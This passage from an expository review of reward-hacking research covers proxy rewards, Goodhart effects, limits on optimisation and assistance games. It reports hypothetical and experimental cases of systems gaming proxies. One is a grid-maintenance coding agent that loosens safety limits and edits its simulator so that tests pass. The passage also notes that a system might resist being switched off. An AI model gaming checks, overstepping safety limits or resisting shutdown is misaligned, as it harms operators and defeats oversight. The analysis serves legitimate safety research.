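By contrast, if a finite set of policies contains at least two that visit states and actions with different frequencies, then every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually changing the true reward into a function that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. Just before the first reversal, the two policies must tie, and the function at that point treats them as equal without reversing any ranking. In the table, lowering B's score from 6 produces a tie with C at 0, and the ranking reverses only below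 0.

This does not help designers much, because the construction starts from the true reward. If they could restrict a system to a short list of policies, they might do better to test each policy directly.

### How worrying is this result?

The definition treats a loss of 0.05 the same as a disaster. Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict, and suggest that later work could ignore small reversals or weight each one by how likely training is to produce it. The definition also counts reversals that are unlikely to matter in practice. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because the robot could in principle solve climate change while getting a low score for dishes, but it is very unlikely to discover this policy while learning to wash dishes.

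Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. They cite earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and found hacking in five.

The theorem therefore rules out only the guarantee that every rise in the proxy is an improvement, and doesn't imply that the losses will be large. In the two-feature example, weighting happiness twice as heavily as beauty made the proxy hackable in this sense, but the loss in true utility from maximising it was only 0.17.

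Even a reward for only a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is a proxy for the broader human values it leaves out, so some increases in that reward could conflict with those values. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then testing that policy before deployment.

### Doing no worse than the base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) finds unhackability too restrictive and starts from how designers choose proxies in practice. The designers of a traffic system might reward average speed because, in ordinary traffic, higher speeds are correlated with shorter journeys. The paper therefore requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ across the states and actions that the base policy visits. This excludes functions that nobody would call a proxy, such as the true reward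 with its sign reversed.

*Reward hacking*, on their definition, occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

In their traffic simulation, the base policy is human-like driving and the true reward is the negative of total commute time. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Cars already on the motorway moved faster, but cars on the ramps were stuck, so total commute time was far longer than under human-like driving.

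The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same proxy. Suppose a base policy picks A, B and C from the table equally often. The correlation between proxy and true reward is then about 0.80, and the base policy's average true reward is 5.3. Maximising the proxy leads to A, which has a true reward of 10. The proxy is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but maximising it isn't reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

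Adding an option D, with a proxy reward of 20 and a true reward of −100, leaves the correlation at 0.80 if the base policy never picks D. But a system that maximises the proxy will choose D. This could happen even if the correlation under the base policy were perfect.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments. In each one the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone produced a policy with a much lower true reward:

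| Environment | How the proxy differs from the true reward | True reward of the base policy | True reward after training on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 |
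| Chatbot | Uses a small reward model in place of a large one | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards standing where every plant looks watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

The figures are medians over five training runs, and each row has its own scale. The first three environments come from earlier work that presented them as examples of reward hacking, so the table is good evidence that the definition fits known cases but not of how often correlated proxies fail.

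A harmful policy can also pass the threshold if the base policy is bad. For example, a trained policy for insulin dosing would pass if it harmed patients slightly less than the base policy did. Like Neth's actual proxy loss, the definition compares the result with the starting point and ignores how much better the system could have done. Laidlaw and colleagues also use the correlation to calculate how strongly to penalise departures from the base policy, a remedy covered in the next section.

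### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

Wang and colleagues propose the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*, which holds that reward hacking happens because a reward compresses complicated human aims into a simple score. Many different behaviours then receive the same score, as when a checker looks only at final answers. They don't say how much compression is too much. As the finite case shows, losing distinctions doesn't by itself reverse a ranking, but it can give good and bad behaviour the same score, so that optimisation favours neither.

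In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy quantify the information that a safe proxy needs. In their model, a system chooses a policy and the environment then produces an *outcome*, which can be an entire history of events. The true reward $r^*$ lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the outcome, however it came about. They call such objectives *consequentialist*. The designers write a proxy reward $\hat r$ in advance. The system then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

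One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its designers reward it for reducing outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid each trick once they noticed it, but there are too many to list in advance.

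Two baselines define what counts as catastrophic:

- The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the highest expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- The *primordial value* $\bar V$ is the highest expected true reward that a system can achieve by maximising an objective chosen without such information. If a robot understood the world perfectly and maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images, it might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

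Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to zero and the contemporary value to be well above it. They call an average true reward catastrophic if it is below the *safety threshold* $V^\dagger$, which can be anywhere from $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ to $V_0$. Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when a system maximises the best uninformed objective. If the designers set the threshold at $V_0$, any average true reward lower than an untrained system's is catastrophic.

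The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which a system that knows its environment could bring the outcome about, averaged over all the environments it might face. Let $p$ be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 states that if the system's expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

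The left-hand side is the *mutual information* between the true reward and the proxy, which is the number of bits of information the proxy carries about what the designers want. Any fixed-length message from which the system could build the proxy must be at least this long. $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, and the KL divergence uses base-2 logarithms. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they are independent of what is attainable.

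### Why the information adds up

A restaurant guide shows why attainability matters so much. A traveller will visit one of $L$ cities, but the guide must be printed before anyone knows which one. Only a small share $\bar V$ of restaurants are safe, and knowing about the restaurants in one city doesn't help in another. The traveller will go to the city's highest-rated restaurant. The guide therefore needs a good recommendation for most of the cities, even though the traveller will visit only one.

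The simplified proof by Marklund and colleagues has the same structure. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Each outcome also has a random label from 1 to $L$, and only outcomes with one particular label are attainable, so each outcome has an attainability of $1/L$. The designers have to write the proxy before anyone knows which label will be the attainable one.

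For each label $i$, let $\hat V_i$ be the probability that the outcome with the highest proxy reward is safe. If the proxy contained no information, this probability would be $\bar V$. Raising it to $\hat V_i$ takes at least $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{Bern}(\hat V_i)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V))$ bits of information. Information about the outcomes with one label is useless for the others, so the proxy must contain at least the sum of these amounts over all labels.

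The system's overall probability of a safe outcome, $\hat V$, is the average of $\hat V_i$ over all the labels. Because KL divergence is convex, the cheapest way to reach a given average is to make every $\hat V_i$ the same. The proxy therefore needs at least

$$L \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(\hat V)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V)\big)$$

bits, which is the bound in the theorem with $L = 1/p$. The general proof also allows negative rewards, which it replaces with zero. This can raise the baseline, but by no more than $\bar\sigma/2$.

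### From megabytes to terabytes

Marklund and colleagues don't calculate the bound for particular inputs, so the figures in this part are an independent calculation with invented ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline term $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01. The KL factor is then

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33 \text{ bits}.$$

If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 billion bits (about 290 megabytes) of information about the true reward.

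That would be a lot to collect by asking people to compare pairs of outcomes. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 billion of them. Gao and colleagues used 100,000 in their main data set. But 290 megabytes isn't obviously out of reach, since large language models train on far more human writing than that, and some of it contains information about what people want.

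Marklund and colleagues further assume that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent, which is a long record of prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes. Any particular safe outcome is unlikely to be attainable, so the designers would need to specify millions or billions of them, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes.

However, describing an outcome in full can take much more information than the theorem requires. The KL factor depends on how many bits it takes to *identify* a safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a hundred outcomes is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 6.6 bits, however long its full description would be. It would take a terabyte (8 trillion bits) only if about one outcome in $2^{8\text{ trillion}}$ were safe.

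The table shows how the bound depends on the baseline term when the threshold is 0.5 and attainability is one in a billion:

| Baseline term | KL factor | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 bits | 92 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 2.33 bits | 290 megabytes |
| One in a million | 9.0 bits | 1.1 gigabytes |
| $10^{-100}$ | 165 bits | 21 gigabytes |
| $2^{-8\text{ trillion}}$ | 4 trillion bits | 500 million terabytes |

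The primordial value concerns outcomes that a system can bring about by maximising some objective. Safe outcomes may be rare among these, but still far more common than in the last row. They could be as rare as in the last row if "outcomes" included every possible string of data, because almost all such strings are noise. The theorem supports the claim that a safe proxy needs a lot of information if attainability is very low, but the example gives far too little support for the claim that it needs terabytes.

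### Testing the assumptions

The paper appeared in March 2026, and no one seems to have published a reply. Its least realistic assumption is probably that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Someone who doesn't want an agent to black out one town won't want it to black out the next either, and designers routinely rely on this kind of generalisation.

Theorem 2 allows a limited form of it by dividing outcomes into groups, or *cells*. Every outcome in a cell has the same true reward, but knowing one cell's reward doesn't help predict another's. The bound is the same as before, except that $p$ is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

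Marklund and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. At one extreme, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, so the cell is no more attainable than any of its members. But if outcomes are attainable independently of one another, the difference can be large. Suppose that each policy leads to a definite outcome, and that a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about one in a thousand. If no cell is more attainable than this, the bound in the example falls from 290 megabytes to 290 bytes. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes, and the theorem doesn't determine where.

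A single very attainable cell would also make the bound tiny. Suppose one cell consisted of all outcomes in which the agent switches itself off and the grid carries on as before. The agent could almost always attain it, so the bound would fall to two or three bits. Writing such an objective may still be hard. Theorem 2 assumes that everything in a cell is equally good, but a real description of "carrying on as before" could include cases where the agent has only made the sensors read as they did before. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

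Both theorems also assume that rewards are independent of what is attainable. This assumption is false if people have arranged the world to make acceptable outcomes easy to achieve, or if destroying things is generally easier than building them. In either case, the bound would not apply, and the information needed could be less or more than it specifies.

The designers in the model also have to finish the proxy before the system learns about its environment. If they could wait until they knew which outcomes were attainable, they would need information about only one label. With the numbers above, that would reduce the requirement in the simplified proof from 2.3 billion bits to 2.3 bits.

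In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) take advantage of this. Their method trains a policy on a flawed proxy and collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. It then learns a correction to the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high, and repeats the process. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it needed substantially fewer preferences to produce good policies than methods that learned a reward from scratch.

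This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the corrections depend on what the system does in its environment. A few corrections may be enough when the proxy is wrong mainly about the behaviour that training happens to find. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the preferences by computer, and their policies could fail in simulation without hurting anyone. The method would be much less useful if the first failure were catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the proxy while the system is in use, which raises problems that a later section covers.

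The system in the model has a perfect description of its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitably constrained system can do better than the contemporary value even with very little information, a result they call Goldilocks' law. They also acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then deploy models with frozen parameters. Such a model isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective in use, so the theorems don't directly cover it.

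Marklund and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. The two statements are compatible because an objective can be unsafe to maximise even if no deployed system maximises it. A frozen model might still behave as if it were pursuing such an objective, but Turner's argument about reward is a reason not to assume that it does. Marklund and colleagues leave open the conditions under which frozen models are safe.

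## Does it help to optimise less?

Designers who can't write an objective that is safe to maximise can use a flawed one and stop well short of its maximum. How far they can safely optimise it depends mainly on how often the proxy makes very large errors, and on whether those errors raise the scores of bad candidates.

Suppose a chatbot writes $N$ answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The answers' true values follow a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores 999 in every 1,000 answers correctly but scores the other one 10 points too high, perhaps because of an odd phrase. Before selection, the correlation between score and true value is about 0.95.

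| Answers | Chance that an overrated answer wins | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 2.5 |

If a search includes an overrated answer, that answer almost always wins, though its true value is only average. A search of 10 answers rarely includes one. A search of 1,000 does more often than not, and the loss outweighs the benefit of having more good answers to choose from. Among searches of up to a few thousand answers, those with between 100 and 200 do best.

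Beyond about 3,000 answers, the true value rises again because the search includes several overrated answers and the reward model picks the best of them. This recovery depends on every error being the same size. If some errors were far larger than others, a longer search could find answers that are more overrated instead of better.

### Which tail is heavier?

The *tail* of a distribution is the part with extreme values, and it is heavy if very large values are not much rarer than large ones. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of strong selection depends largely on the tails of the error and the true value. They select candidates whose score $U = V + X$ exceeds a threshold, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error, and study how $V$ changes among those candidates as the threshold rises. In most of their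 results, $X$ is independent of $V$.

An invented example shows the main cases. True values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a random candidate averages 0.5. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the exponential errors exceed $x$ with probability $e^{-10x}$. The power-law errors exceed $x$ with probability $(0.05/x)^3$ for any $x$ above 0.05. The table gives the average true value of the candidates that pass.

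| Threshold | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

A candidate with true value $v$ passes a threshold $u$ if its error exceeds $u - v$. With exponential errors, the probability of this is

$$e^{-10(u-v)} = e^{-10u}\,e^{10v}.$$

Raising the threshold multiplies every candidate's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of candidates that pass stays the same. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *weak* Goodhart effect, because further optimisation is useless but does no harm.

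With power-law errors, a candidate with true value $v$ passes a threshold $u$ with probability proportional to $1/(u-v)^3$. At a threshold of 1.1, the best candidates are about 1,300 times as likely to pass as the worst. At a threshold of 10, they are only 1.4 times as likely, so the threshold barely separates good candidates from bad ones, and the average true value of those that pass falls back towards 0.5. This is a *strong* Goodhart effect, in which further optimisation lowers the true value.

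Normal errors have such a light tail that raising the threshold favours good candidates even more. But almost no candidates pass the higher thresholds, whereas with power-law errors about one in 21,000 passes a threshold of 2.

If true values have a heavy tail too, extreme scores usually come from whichever has the heavier tail, the true value or the error. Suppose the true value exceeds a large number $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, and the error does so with probability $1/x^4$. An extreme score usually comes from an extreme true value or an extreme error, but not both. Among candidates that score above 100, the true value is the extreme one about 99% of the time. If the two exponents are swapped, the error is the extreme one about 99% of the time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the true value has the heavier tail, its correlation with the score approaches 1 among the very top candidates.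 When the error has the heavier tail, the correlation among top candidates becomes negative.

In all of these cases, independence means that a better candidate has at least as good a chance of passing as a worse one. The candidates that pass therefore can't be worse on average than a random choice, even when too much selection loses earlier gains.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation before selection is $\rho$, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the smallest safe selection is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

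This rule can be much too cautious. Under it, the chatbot's designers would keep about a third of the answers, although picking the best of 100 works better. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own examples, where true values also have a heavy tail, the rule gives a limit of one candidate in 256, but harm began only at around one in four million.

### When bad candidates get the largest errors

Selection can do net harm if the errors depend on the true value. Suppose the chatbot's odd phrase appears mostly in dangerous advice, so that overrated answers have an average true value of −5, and the reward model adds 20 points to them instead of 10. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers then gives an expected true value of 1.8, but this falls to −1.8 with 1,000 answers.

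El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that raising the threshold can make the average true value of the candidates that pass fall without limit. In their construction, true values can be arbitrarily low, and worse candidates have errors with heavier tails. The errors average zero and have the same variance for every candidate, so checking those two statistics would not reveal the problem.

The weight of the error's tail can also mislead when errors depend on true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which the true value $V$ is never negative and averages 1, and candidates with low true values tend to get the largest errors. The error exceeds $x$ with probability $(\eta/x)^{b-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. For high thresholds $u$,

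$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > u] \approx \left(\frac{\eta}{u}\right)^{b-1}.$$

The average true value falls towards zero, its minimum, and falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. With $\eta = 1$ and a threshold of 10, the average is about 0.01 for $b = 3$ and 0.001 for $b = 4$.

This reversal comes partly from comparing equal thresholds. The fraction of candidates that pass is also about $(\eta/u)^{b-1}$, so far fewer pass when the tail is light. If designers keep the top 1% in each case, the average true value is about 0.01 in both. The harm comes from the link between large errors and bad candidates. When Majka and El-Mhamdi link the two in a milder way, with normal distributions and a true value that varies more than the error, the true value keeps rising with the threshold. They call this a *benign* form of Goodhart's law, because the correlation between score and true value still fades.

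Feedback between a system and its users could produce harmful errors of this kind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions gradually shift what its user asks for. The measure of user satisfaction underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the recommender, measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true score was 56,539, but the version with the highest measured score had a true score of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling.

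*Take Goodhart Seriously* (October 2025) argues that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out and so are unlikely to have a lighter tail than the true objective. This is a judgement about likelihood. Having many sources of error doesn't guarantee a heavy tail, since many small, independent errors would add up to a roughly normal distribution, which has a light tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

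The same paper points out that nobody can measure the tail of the error without a formal description of the true objective, so nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It concludes that developers need to limit optimisation with a safety margin. They could stop training early, or restrict what a model can represent so that it can't optimise past the limit. But it is hard to know how large the margin should be when the breaking point is unknown. The results of Gao and colleagues also give little reason to expect a smaller policy to help, since their two policies overoptimised about equally.

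### Penalising distance from the base policy

In practice, developers often limit a language model's reinforcement learning by penalising its distance from the pretrained model. With a KL penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\lambda$ sets the optimisation pressure. The best policy gives each answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}$. Each extra point of reward therefore multiplies an answer's odds by $e^\lambda$.

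The penalty works well if the reward has a light tail under the base policy. For any policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$, and any $t > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{tr}\big].$$

If the reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term equals $t\sigma^2/2$, and the best choice of $t$ gives a bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A divergence of 2 therefore allows an average improvement of at most two standard deviations. The same argument gives the earlier bound by Aouad and colleagues on the improvement in *true* reward, so a KL limit also restricts how much a policy can improve what its designers wanted.

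If the reward has a power-law tail, the average of $e^{tr}$ is infinite for every $t > 0$, so the inequality sets no limit. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa and colleagues, 2024), a heavy-tailed reward always allows some policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a low penalty and a low true reward.

One such policy follows the base policy except that, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, it picks an answer whose error exceeds $t$. If the base policy produces such answers with probability $p_t$, this adds at least about $\varepsilon t$ to the average proxy reward, while the KL divergence is at most $\varepsilon \ln(1/p_t)$. Suppose $p_t = 1/t^3$. If $t$ is one million and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the proxy reward rises by about 1,000 and the divergence is at most 0.04. If $t$ is $10^{12}$ and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the proxy reward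 rises by about a million and the divergence is below 0.0001. The true reward barely changes in either case if the errors are independent of it.

With exponential errors, $\ln(1/p_t)$ grows in proportion to $t$, so the penalty keeps pace with the extra reward. With power-law errors, it grows only with the logarithm of $t$. The result shows that such policies exist, though training might not find them. Developers can also cap the reward, which restores a limit on the reward from rare errors. But a capped reward gives all answers above the cap the same score, including any that really are exceptional.

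Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} - 1\right)^2,$$

where $x$ runs over states and actions, and the probabilities reflect how often each policy visits them. Squaring the ratio makes it very expensive to favour something that the base policy almost never does. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.04 in the example has a chi-squared divergence of about a trillion.

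This penalty has a direct connection to the correlation $r$ between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, and write the proxy as $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an uncorrelated error. A new policy can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If it raises the proxy by $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$, the true reward therefore changes by

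$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the formula allows a fall of up to 0.25. Designers can therefore guarantee an improvement over the base policy if they keep the divergence small enough relative to the gain in proxy reward.

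To use the guarantee, the chatbot's designers need a good estimate of the correlation, which is hard to get when errors are rare. If they checked the true values of 500 ordinary answers, there would be a 61% chance that none of them was overrated. The designers would then estimate a correlation of 1, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

### Stopping when the objectives conflict

Early stopping limits the length of training instead of the distance from the base policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric account of when to stop. The achievable combinations of how often a policy takes each action in each state form a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the account, the proxy and the intended objective diverge when optimisation pushes the policy onto a face where they conflict.

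A small example has two frequencies, $x$ and $y$, which can't be negative or add up to more than 4. The proxy reward is $2x + y$ and the true reward is $x + 2y$. Training starts at $(1, 1)$ and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Both rewards rise until the policy reaches the edge where $x + y = 4$, and the true reward goes from 3 to 5.67. From there the policy can raise the proxy only by trading $y$ for $x$, which lowers the true reward to 4 by the time training ends at $(4, 0)$.

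Designers can avoid this fall without knowing the true reward exactly if they know an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the two rewards' directions. A step can't lower the true reward if its direction is within $90° - \theta$ of the proxy's. In the example, the two rewards are 37° apart, so the limit for steps is 53°. Training first moves straight along the proxy's direction, which is within the limit. The next steps would slide along the edge at 72° to that direction, which exceeds the limit, so training stops with a true reward of 5.67.

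The rule gives up some value in return for this safety. The best achievable true reward in the example is 8, at $(0, 4)$, but training on this proxy would never lead there. The rule can also stop training when continuing would help. If the true reward were $3x + y$, which is even closer to the proxy, moving along the edge would raise it from 8.67 to 12. Designers who know only that the angle is at most 37° can't distinguish this case from the harmful one, so they have to stop in both.

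### Sampling from the top instead of taking the best

Taylor (2016) proposed a different limit on optimisation in *Quantilizers*. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a base distribution by proxy score, then draws one at random from the top fraction $q$. For example, a system might rank the plans that a person could plausibly write and pick one at random from the best 1%.

No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution $\pi_0$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, the expected cost therefore satisfies

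$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a).$$

With $q = 0.01$, the expected cost is at most 100 times what it would be under the base distribution. This bound holds however badly the proxy fails, even if the designers don't know what the cost is. Best-of-$N$ sampling has a similar bound, because it can make an answer at most $N$ times as likely as under the base distribution.

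A factor of 100 is reassuring only if the base distribution is very safe. If one ordinary plan in a million causes a disaster, the quantilizer's risk of causing one is at most 1 in 10,000 per attempt. If one plan in 1,000 does, the risk could be as high as 10%. The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. A system that quantilizes each of ten steps separately with $q = 0.01$ could make a particular harmful sequence $100^{10}$ times as likely. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but it requires a trustworthy base distribution over them.

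In the original chatbot example, where errors add 10 points, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has an expected true value of 1.7. With $q = 0.01$ this rises to 2.4, slightly more than the best of 100 answers gives. But with $q = 0.001$ it falls to about zero, because the top 0.1% consists almost entirely of overrated answers. Designers still have to choose a suitable $q$, and they can't calculate it if they don't know how common the errors are.

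The limit on harm also applies to benefits. If the base distribution gives a brilliant plan a one-in-a-million chance, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. The method therefore suits tasks where a very good ordinary solution is enough, and is much less useful for finding something that people would almost never think of.

### Some pressure beats none

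Specifying a safe objective for a very capable system may take an enormous amount of information, as the previous section explained. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also contains a more hopeful theorem, called *Goldilocks' law*. However few bits of information about the true reward the designers can provide, optimising some proxy within that limit at some pressure $\lambda > 0$ does better than the best uninformed policy. The system maximises its expected proxy reward minus a KL penalty, as above, and its base distribution is a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The theorem requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward.

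Very light pressure shows why this is plausible. Let $\hat Q(\pi)$ and $Q^*(\pi)$ be the expected proxy reward and true reward of a policy $\pi$. For small $\lambda$, optimisation changes the average true reward by approximately

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat Q(\pi),\, Q^*(\pi)\big),$$

where the covariance is over policies in the base distribution. If it is positive on average across the environments the system might face, a little optimisation helps. Even a very crude proxy can meet this condition.

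Goldilocks' law doesn't give the right value of $\lambda$ or a way to find it. It guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the one a particular company has trained may be unsuitable at every level of optimisation pressure. The improvement may also be tiny, and it is measured against an uninformed policy, which is harmless but useless. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting a system's capabilities also limits the value it can produce, and they call reducing the risk without this sacrifice an important open problem.

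### Knowing when to stop

All these methods have a setting that someone must choose, such as $\lambda$, $q$ or the length of training. The obvious approach is to increase the optimisation pressure gradually and watch the results. Neth considers a version of this called "chill optimization", in which designers optimise the best proxy they have until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. They need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but they don't need to measure it exactly.

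That is realistic for some systems. If people can judge the chatbot's answers reliably, checking 50 winning answers at each setting would usually reveal that true value drops from 2.3 at 100 answers to 1.4 at 1,000. The designers could then go back to 100. But if the odd phrase misleads people as well as the reward model, more checks won't help.

Neth argues that it is hard in general to know whether true utility is rising or falling, because utility may depend on things nobody can measure and harm may arrive late. A news app that sends more alerts might see more readers every day for a year, then lose many of them when their subscriptions come up for renewal. By then the developers may have increased the number of alerts several times.

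True utility may also fall for reasons unrelated to the optimisation. Neth gives the examples of a natural disaster and of hostile agents who make things worse while the system is doing some good. Designers who stop whenever things get worse would sometimes switch off a useful system. They could also leave a harmful system running because good luck elsewhere hides the damage. If the system affects only some people, like the random half of the app's readers who got extra alerts, designers can compare them with the people it doesn't affect. They can't make this comparison when a system affects everyone at once.

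Even if designers notice in time that true utility is falling, stopping may not leave them better off than when they started, because it may have been falling from the first step. Neth also points out that the strategy assumes an AI system will let people switch it off, which it may not do.

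## Why would a machine unsure of its objective defer to people?

A machine with a fixed objective usually can't achieve it once it is switched off. It therefore has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody has given it a desire to survive. Russell's example is a machine told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stay on because it can't fetch the coffee otherwise.

Russell proposes building machines that aim at what people want but are uncertain what that is. Such a machine may have a reason to *defer*, which means leaving a decision to a person when it could act on its own estimate. If the person refuses a plan, the plan was probably bad for them, so asking first should serve the machine's objective better than carrying out the plan.

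### Russell's three principles

Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls the usual approach to AI, in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it, the *standard model*. Economists, statisticians and control engineers use the same approach when they maximise profit or minimise a loss. Russell thinks the approach came from mistakenly applying a definition of human intelligence to machines. People act intelligently when they choose actions that they can expect to achieve their own objectives, and they are entitled to those objectives, but a machine should pursue people's objectives.

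Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out three principles for the people who design such machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The first principle makes the true objective the machine's goal. The second rules out certainty about what that objective is. In the earlier example, such certainty would have kept the publication program from learning from the head's refusals. The machine's aim of serving people stays fixed while it keeps revising its estimate of what would serve them.

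Uncertainty alone doesn't change how a machine acts. If the publication program could never learn anything more about the head, it would act as if it were certain that splitting a study was worth 1.5, the average over its two hypotheses. Russell points out that replacing uncertainty with an average is valid only if no more evidence can arrive. When the machine can still learn what people want, it may do better to wait, ask or watch.

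### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and a machine both aim at the person's objective, which only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard definition, and their title is the game's older name. A parameter $\theta$ describes the person's preferences. The person knows $\theta$, while the machine has only a prior over its possible values. At each step, both players see the state $s_t$ and choose their actions, $a^H_t$ for the human and $a^R_t$ for the robot. Each then sees what the other did. They share a single reward, so the best pair of policies maximises

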